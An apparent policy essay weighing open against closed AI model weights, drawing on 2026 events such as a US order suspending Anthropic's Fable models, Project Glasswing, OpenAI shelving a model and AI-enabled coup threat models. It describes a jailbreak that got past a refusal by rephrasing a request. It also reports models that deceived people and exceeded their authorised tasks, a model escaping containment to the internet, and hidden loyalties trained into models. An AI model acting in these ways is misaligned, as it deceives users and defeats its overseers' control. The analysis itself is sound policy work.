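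To test filtering as a safeguard, independent teams would need to spend months trying to restore the missing biology knowledge to a filtered model as large as Kimi K3. If that cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, critics would have good reason to accept the filtered model's release as far as biology is concerned. If it cost a few thousand dollars, supporters should stop citing filtering as a reason to publish.

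## What companies and governments have done with control of closed models

The case for keeping weights closed depends on somebody restricting dangerous models when necessary without restricting the others. In 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI all restricted access to closed models, with very different results.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to vetted security teams. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own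 foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A few vetted security teams |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
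| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, while others waited |

The legal ground was a risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The concern seems to have started with Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026), Fable refused to review some code for security issues, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, and it pointed out the flaws.

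*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration attack Fable had written. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere.

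The government has its own assessment, which outsiders can't check. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to reimpose them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models.

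The public therefore got a better filter against a method that may not have been very dangerous, but defenders lost their best tools for up to 18 days. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access and that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain it.

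Some people suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. But officials also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic wasn't their only target.

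The Pentagon dispute also supports the case for closed models. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it controlled access to Claude. A developer that has published its weights can't stop an army from using them, even if its licence prohibits military use.

#### What open models could replace

Customers who lost Fable had substitutes for ordinary programming almost at once. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that companies turned to open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai within a week. Anyone who had already downloaded such a model didn't need to do anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules also exempt widely disseminated software. That exemption seems to fit published weights better than closed models.

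Security teams had a worse fallback because leading open models were still months behind closed ones in hacking. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models reportedly did most of what Fable did but were unlikely to match Mythos soon. Kimi K3, which Moonshot called competitive with Fable (Fortune, 2026), came out only in mid-July, when Fable was already back.

### Project Glasswing

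Anthropic had voluntarily restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April but did not put on general sale. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair the flaws first.

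Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a closed model. The company's *Project Glasswing* announcement lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June, the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

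This is better evidence of protection than the June suspension, because the partners used the delay to find flaws. But nobody can count the attacks the project prevented, and the 10,000 figure includes every flaw found, whether or not it was repaired. Anthropic acknowledged that checking and patching had become the slow part.

The project also excluded nearly everyone who was likely to need it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if only 100,000 did, its 200 partners would be 0.2% of them. A security company among the partners could also use Mythos to improve its products while a competitor waited for an invitation. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful, but objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". His objection applies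 more to who chose the partners than to how few there were. A secret head start has to be limited to a fairly small group, but somebody other than the developer could choose its members using published criteria.

After the government intervened, Anthropic no longer had the final say either. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes Lutnick's second letter, which restored Mythos 5 only to organisations on a government list that he could change "at any time". A hospital supplier in Europe could meet Anthropic's security requirements and still have to wait for US government approval. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models.

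The exclusion has since narrowed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and biologists can apply for access to the latest Mythos, and anybody can buy Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. The public still can't use the model's full abilities in hacking and biology.

In April, a software maintainer outside Glasswing could have searched for flaws with an open model, but would probably have missed many that Mythos could find. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models in six to 12 months. By October, the open model GLM-5.3 was already only slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. Both maintainers outside Glasswing and attackers could then use a model nearly as capable at hacking.

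### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after the model did badly in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

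This is the clearest of the three cases of a developer restricting a model for the public's benefit. An agent that exceeds its instructions could delete a customer's files or spend their money. Customers lost nothing they already had, but they waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

It is weaker evidence for closed weights than it may seem, because a developer of open models, such as Moonshot, could also keep a model's weights to itself if it found such faults before release. Closed weights give a developer an extra option only if it finds the faults after release.

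People with a capable open model could have kept working as before and tested that model for the same faults. They couldn't test GPT-6.1, so they had to trust OpenAI's judgement that it was unsafe, as they would have had to trust a judgement that it was safe. Shelving a model keeps it only from customers, because the developer still has the weights and decides whether its own staff use them.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

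A developer can restrict a model only while nobody else has the weights. If a foreign intelligence service steals them, switching off the public version would take the model away from legitimate users and leave the thief's copy running. The thief would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. It sets out five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It concludes that protection against those states would take much more investment over several years. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

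As one of its security measures, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a file the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) in a little over four hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take 18 days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can carry the weights out on a hard drive.

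Developers publish little about how well such measures work, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, which was not reassuring in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI had another containment failure when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October as a result. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A model reaching the internet is different from somebody copying its weights, but both involve a failure of the barriers around a company's most valuable systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so anyone who gets access to a similar model could use it to look for a way into an AI company.

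This suggests that closed weights protect the public better against amateurs and ordinary criminals than against the governments with the most to gain, though none of it shows that a state has stolen a frontier model. Those governments can also try distillation.

### Giving up revenue

The developer also has to be willing to lose money. OpenAI delayed a flagship model while competing closely with Anthropic, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Both decisions count in the companies' favour, but their cost was limited. OpenAI had a replacement within weeks of the planned release, and Anthropic charged its partners for use beyond their free credits. A harder test would be a popular model with a fault that its developer couldn't fix.

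Fable might have been that test, but the two sides disagree about whether it was dangerous. Anthropic put sales ahead of safety if Sacks was right, but if Anthropic was right, it only declined to withdraw a sound product on weak evidence. Anthropic had business reasons both to resist and to settle quickly. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public.

Good open models make it more expensive for a developer to withdraw a closed model. When Fable disappeared, customers found substitutes within days, and some may not have come back. The freedom to leave that protects a hospital group from high prices also means that a developer can lose customers by withdrawing a model, even when it has a good reason. Rules that applied to every developer would reduce this problem among closed companies, but they couldn't remove open models that people had already downloaded.

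### Oversight from outside

A developer that judges its own models may be mistaken or biased by its financial interests. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also had private access to examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. But METR had no authority to make Anthropic act on this finding.

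The Commerce Department had the authority to act but little procedure for doing so. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't use the scheme, which makes it less voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

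The courts gave little protection in the time available. A legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Its case was serious because the department had said for years that using software over the internet wasn't an export. But Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the company sued. Foreign users had even less recourse, because they couldn't vote out the government that had cut them off.

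Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law could still allow an emergency order to take effect within 90 minutes. It could then require officials to show independent evaluators their evidence within a few days, and end the order after a month unless a court renewed it.

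## Which threats open weights reduce and which they worsen

Publishing a model's weights can reduce one danger and worsen another, so people who disagree about open weights are often worried about different things. CSET observes that when the evidence on open models is ambiguous, people tend to go by whichever issue they already consider most important. The two-period model used a single number, h, for how well release protects against entrenchment, but h may be high against a supplier that overcharges and close to zero against a general with an army of robots.

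### A few companies dominating the market

Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, points out that these are features of a natural monopoly. Few companies can afford to compete, customers come to depend on them, and the companies can then raise prices or dictate terms. Open weights help mainly at the last step, by giving customers an alternative.

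Open weights do less to address the cost of competing. According to Davidson and his co-authors, the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold. At those rates, if a frontier model costs $1 billion today, one developed in two years will cost about $6 billion, but matching today's model will take only a ninth of the compute. A company that is behind can therefore keep publishing good models for years without being able to afford to take the lead.

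Publishing weights can also strengthen the developer, which gets outsiders' improvements for free. Seger and colleagues add that the developer can hire people who already know its tools. Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* notes that the big internet platforms championed openness while they were growing and restricted access once they were dominant. An open-weight developer could do the same.

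Open weights help customers a good deal, provided several developers publish near the frontier and several hosts compete to run their models. Open weights have little effect on who owns the data centres.

### A government cutting off users

If a government orders a company to stop serving some group, the group can still use a model with published weights, as long as the group or a host beyond the government's reach already has a copy and the chips to run it.

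An old copy of a model works well as a substitute during a three-week suspension but poorly during a five-year embargo. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation relying on other people's weights may reach a "dead end" if releases stop, because it can't easily rebuild the model on a different mix of data or try another architecture. A country that expects a long embargo needs fully open models or its own developers.

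A determined government could also control the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites warnings that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. If the regional newspaper's machine contained such chips, the government could cut it off about as easily as it could cut off a subscriber to an AI service. Open weights now protect strongly against such cutoffs, but that protection would be weak if remote control of chips became normal.

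### A small group seizing power

Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. The plotters always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors that could remove this need once AI surpasses human experts: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

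#### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person. Suppose that during a crisis an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The builders train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first. If the president gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

Open weights don't prevent a leader from using AI to stage a coup, and they could make it easier. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models not to help with coups and to write the same rule into their contracts with governments. They think a leader acting alone couldn't remove terms of service that are technically enforced. But a leader who had the weights could have engineers fine-tune the rule away. A great power could probably train an obedient model anyway, so published weights would most help rulers who can't train their own.

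#### Secret loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's researchers with AI could order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and armies and ministries could end up using models that have it.

If a company published a suspect model, outsiders could search it for a hidden loyalty, but they might not find it. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model didn't. Open-weight developers rarely publish their training data. A hidden loyalty that survived fine-tuning would also spread to everything people built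 on the published model. And an army is unlikely to publish the models that control its weapons.

#### Exclusive access

A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Davidson and his co-authors accept that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because others could keep the group in check. This is the best argument for open weights as protection against coups.

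How well open weights protect against concentrated power depends on how far open models lag behind the leader, and that lag could matter most when AI begins to automate its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. An open model four months behind could then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that someone who diverted 1% of a leading developer's compute might have the equivalent of a million clever people plotting for them. An opposition party running an open model on one rented machine would have too little compute to compete.

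Open weights also help more against a slow takeover than a fast one. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a national AI project orders robots to surround the White House, and the military can't countermand the order. A good model that journalists had downloaded the month before would make little difference. Venezuela's checks and balances, however, disappeared over ten to twenty years after Hugo Chávez came to power. In that time, journalists, lawyers and opposition parties could make good use of a model that the government couldn't take away.

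#### Sharing capabilities without publishing them

Davidson and colleagues think most capabilities could be public with negligible risk, except those most useful in a coup. They want developers to share access to such dangerous capabilities with several stakeholders, rather than limit it to one person or open it to everyone.

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Military research | Several government bodies, which should oversee its development and use |
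| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

With shared access, a parliamentary committee could use the newest model, which nobody outside the developer would otherwise have, while others monitored its use. But whoever controlled the computers could end that access during a coup. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. A published model would be older, and criminals could use it too, but it would still work during the coup. Shared access is therefore the better protection while institutions function, and published weights are a limited fallback if those institutions stop functioning.

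### An authoritarian state gaining lasting military superiority

In this threat, a state builds better AI than its rivals, uses it to develop decisive weapons or a much larger economy, and then stops anyone else from catching up. Davidson and colleagues add that a successful coup in the leading country could lead to control over the rest of the world. Outsiders might still be able to remove the new rulers if they held only one country, but AI systems could preserve their rule indefinitely if they held every country.

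Amodei considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because the state would keep its best military model secret. He is mostly right about a contest between the United States and China. Both can train strong models, and neither can stop the other's weapons programme by downloading an open model. The strongest open models are also mainly Chinese, so banning Americans from using them wouldn't deprive China's army of them.

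If an American company published the weights of a model more capable than any in China, it would give away some of the United States' lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, publishing would give away at most about six months, though six months could be decisive if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development.

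Open weights make more difference to states that can't train frontier models. A small democracy could use an open model to find flaws in its own defence networks before a larger neighbour did. North Korea or Iran could use the same model for attacks. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that criticises such scenarios for leaving out open models, raises this concern. It also asserts that armies already use open models in combat drones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that drones need tiny image-recognition models, not large language models. Open weights could make regional wars more or less dangerous, but they are unlikely to decide who becomes the dominant power.

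### Mass killing by small groups

To start a pandemic, a small group needs the will, knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and must get past society's defences. Published weights supply knowledge without refusals or monitoring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts.

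Publishing weights does little harm if attackers mainly lack laboratory skill, but a great deal if they mainly lack knowledge. Kokotajlo said he would become much more concerned if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to build a dangerous virus and lacked only the expertise an AI could provide, but nobody in the discussion named ten such groups.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that campaigning in advance for a ban on open weights is worthwhile. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He thinks the government would then panic and ban open weights before anything much worse happened.

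Alexander's argument works only if somebody attempts an attack during that interval. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, and an AI-assisted attempt happens once every five years on average. The chance of any attempt during that year is only about 18%. If AI also makes attempts ten times as common, the chance is about 86%. These numbers are invented, but the chance depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks. Alexander acknowledges this problem, but he expects AI to make attempts more common as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would alarm the public enough.

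The warning would also have to come before anyone published a truly dangerous model. A ban would affect only later releases, and only if foreign governments joined it.

### AI systems escaping human control

A developer might train an AI that pursues aims nobody intended. If it were capable enough, and somebody ran it with too few safeguards, it might copy itself, gather resources and resist being switched off. Open weights increase the number of people who can run such a system, including some who would deliberately let it act without supervision. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can monitor open models centrally, and that it is hard to track where they have spread. But open weights also let outsiders study how models go wrong, which was Greenblatt's main reason for thinking that release might do more good than harm.

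Alexander thinks open models add only a limited risk of takeover. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If closed developers learn to align their models, those models will have that time to warn people about the danger from open ones and prepare for it. If nobody can align AI, the closed models will be dangerous too, and they will come first. He also points out that people who download a model can use it but can't improve it the way a frontier company could. His argument is persuasive about which models would be dangerous first. It is weaker if aligned closed models can't yet protect everybody when the open ones arrive.

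*It Is Untenable* raises the same objection to AI 2027, a scenario in which one American company pulls far ahead and open source is mentioned only once, in passing. The essay asks how a model that frightens its own developers in 2027 could be unimportant in 2028, when anyone might be able to download its equal. Kokotajlo answered, without much confidence, that by then an army of superintelligent systems would probably discover any terrorists using the open model, since access to American intelligence data would give it unprecedented powers of surveillance. He added that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading company would realistically launch first strikes on any rivals that posed a real threat.

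Kokotajlo may be right, but in his account one company's AI makes open models safe by watching everybody. Supporters of open weights would regard that as the disaster they wanted to prevent. The essay also points out that slowing frontier AI development might increase misuse, because open models would remain available while people waited longer for protective AI.

#### Why published weights make a halt harder

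Some researchers want governments to be able to stop AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this ability an "off switch" and treats it as an option worth having even if nobody uses it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement for such a halt:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
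- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more chips than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

Letting people keep using existing models is reasonable only if those models are safe to run. Scher and his co-authors say governments would have to control inference as well as training if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors could go to the few data centres that held the model's weights if these were secret, but would have to check every machine that could run the model if they were public.

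The limit of 16 H100s would cover some of those machines. Spheron's configuration for Kimi K3 uses 32, so its operator would need a monitored facility. A model a quarter of the size might need only about eight and fall below the limit. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They consider limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt.

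Some public models already exceed the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, who estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5×10²⁴. That doesn't defeat their plan, which would let people keep using such models, but a cheater could fine-tune a published model with a small fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control* therefore argues that regulators should judge an open model by its training compute and how well it predicts text, as well as by what it can do on the day of release.

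Better methods also weaken the limits. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ now, and nobody would have to report it. This is why the draft agreement also restricts research.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, says a pause would come too late because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites. This is evidence that hacking tools have spread, but much weaker evidence about whether governments could still prevent superintelligence, which is the purpose of an agreement to pause. Publishing a weak model hardly affects a pause, but publishing one that could automate AI research might make a pause unenforceable.

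### People gradually losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it or any AI rebelling. It argues that economies and governments serve people because people vote, choose what to buy, and do work that economies and governments need. Wages account for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to companies that don't. Workers will then have less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

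Governments could change in the same way. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' earnings, so it may neglect them, as some oil states do. It also no longer needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they would depend for their income on a state that needed them less.

Open weights don't restore the need for human work, and could make it disappear faster. Suppose an accountancy firm employs ten clerks at £30,000 a year each. A closed model could replace all ten for £60,000 a year, and an open one for £20,000. The clerks lose their jobs either way, but the cheaper model gives the firm and its competitors a stronger reason to act quickly. The clerks can download the model too, but nobody will pay them much to run it when anyone can do the same.

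Alexander suggests that open weights could make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but a yeoman owned land, which was scarce and could feed a family. The nearest equivalent is owning chips and power stations, which a download doesn't provide. Even scarce property may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out much stronger.

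Open weights could still help a little. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests in a world that moves too fast for them to follow, and a company would find it harder to turn a delegate against its owner if it ran on the owner's own copy of the model. But they also propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own. Governments would find these rules harder to enforce if open weights let any firm run agents privately.

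*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while employers still needed people, the danger would recede whether or not developers published their weights. If progress continues, wide access to AI affects who owns the tools more than whether employers need workers.

### When protection against one threat increases another

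The most obvious conflict arises because released weights can't be recalled. This prevents a president from taking a model away from a newspaper, but it also prevents a health ministry from taking it away from a terrorist. Sharing a model with several vetted groups instead avoids part of the conflict, as long as nobody controls everyone who does the vetting.

To prepare for a halt, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what people use them for. A ruler could also use this information to find and disconnect opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but argue that without it, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with almost nothing to prevent permanent lock-in. They would limit the inspectors' powers and put several countries in control. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if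 it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before the surveillance prevented anything.

Competition with an authoritarian state can make a coup at home more likely. A government might merge its country's AI companies into one secret project to protect the national lead. Davidson and colleagues warn that this would give a few people exclusive access to the best AI, perhaps for years. Banning open weights to protect that lead would also take away the models the public could fall back on.

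A disaster could have a similar effect. Davidson and his co-authors expect less scrutiny of new AI systems during wars, pandemics and other emergencies, when a head of state may claim special powers. If an open model helped someone start a pandemic, the government might respond by deploying the obedient systems that would make a coup possible. So even someone who cares only about preventing tyranny has a reason to keep virology knowledge out of open models.

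| Threat | Likely effect of open weights | Helps more if | Helps less, or harms, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies dominate the market | Reduce it | Many developers and hosts compete | Releases stop, or one company controls the harness |
| A government cuts off users | Reduce it | Users have copies and chips beyond its reach | The exclusion lasts years, or officials can disable chips |
| A small group seizes power | Reduce it slightly | The takeover is slow and the lag is short | Robots replace soldiers, or the leader's AI pulls far ahead |
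| An authoritarian state gains lasting military superiority | Little difference | Weaker states use them for defence | A rival publishes a model better than the state's own |
| Small groups commit mass killings | Worsen it | Developers remove the dangerous knowledge | Attackers lack only knowledge, and defences are slow |
| AI systems escape human control | Probably worsen it | Outside research makes later models safer | The model can automate AI research, or governments need a halt |
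| People gradually lose influence | Little help, possible harm | People own delegates and the hardware to run them | Cheap models speed up the replacement of workers |
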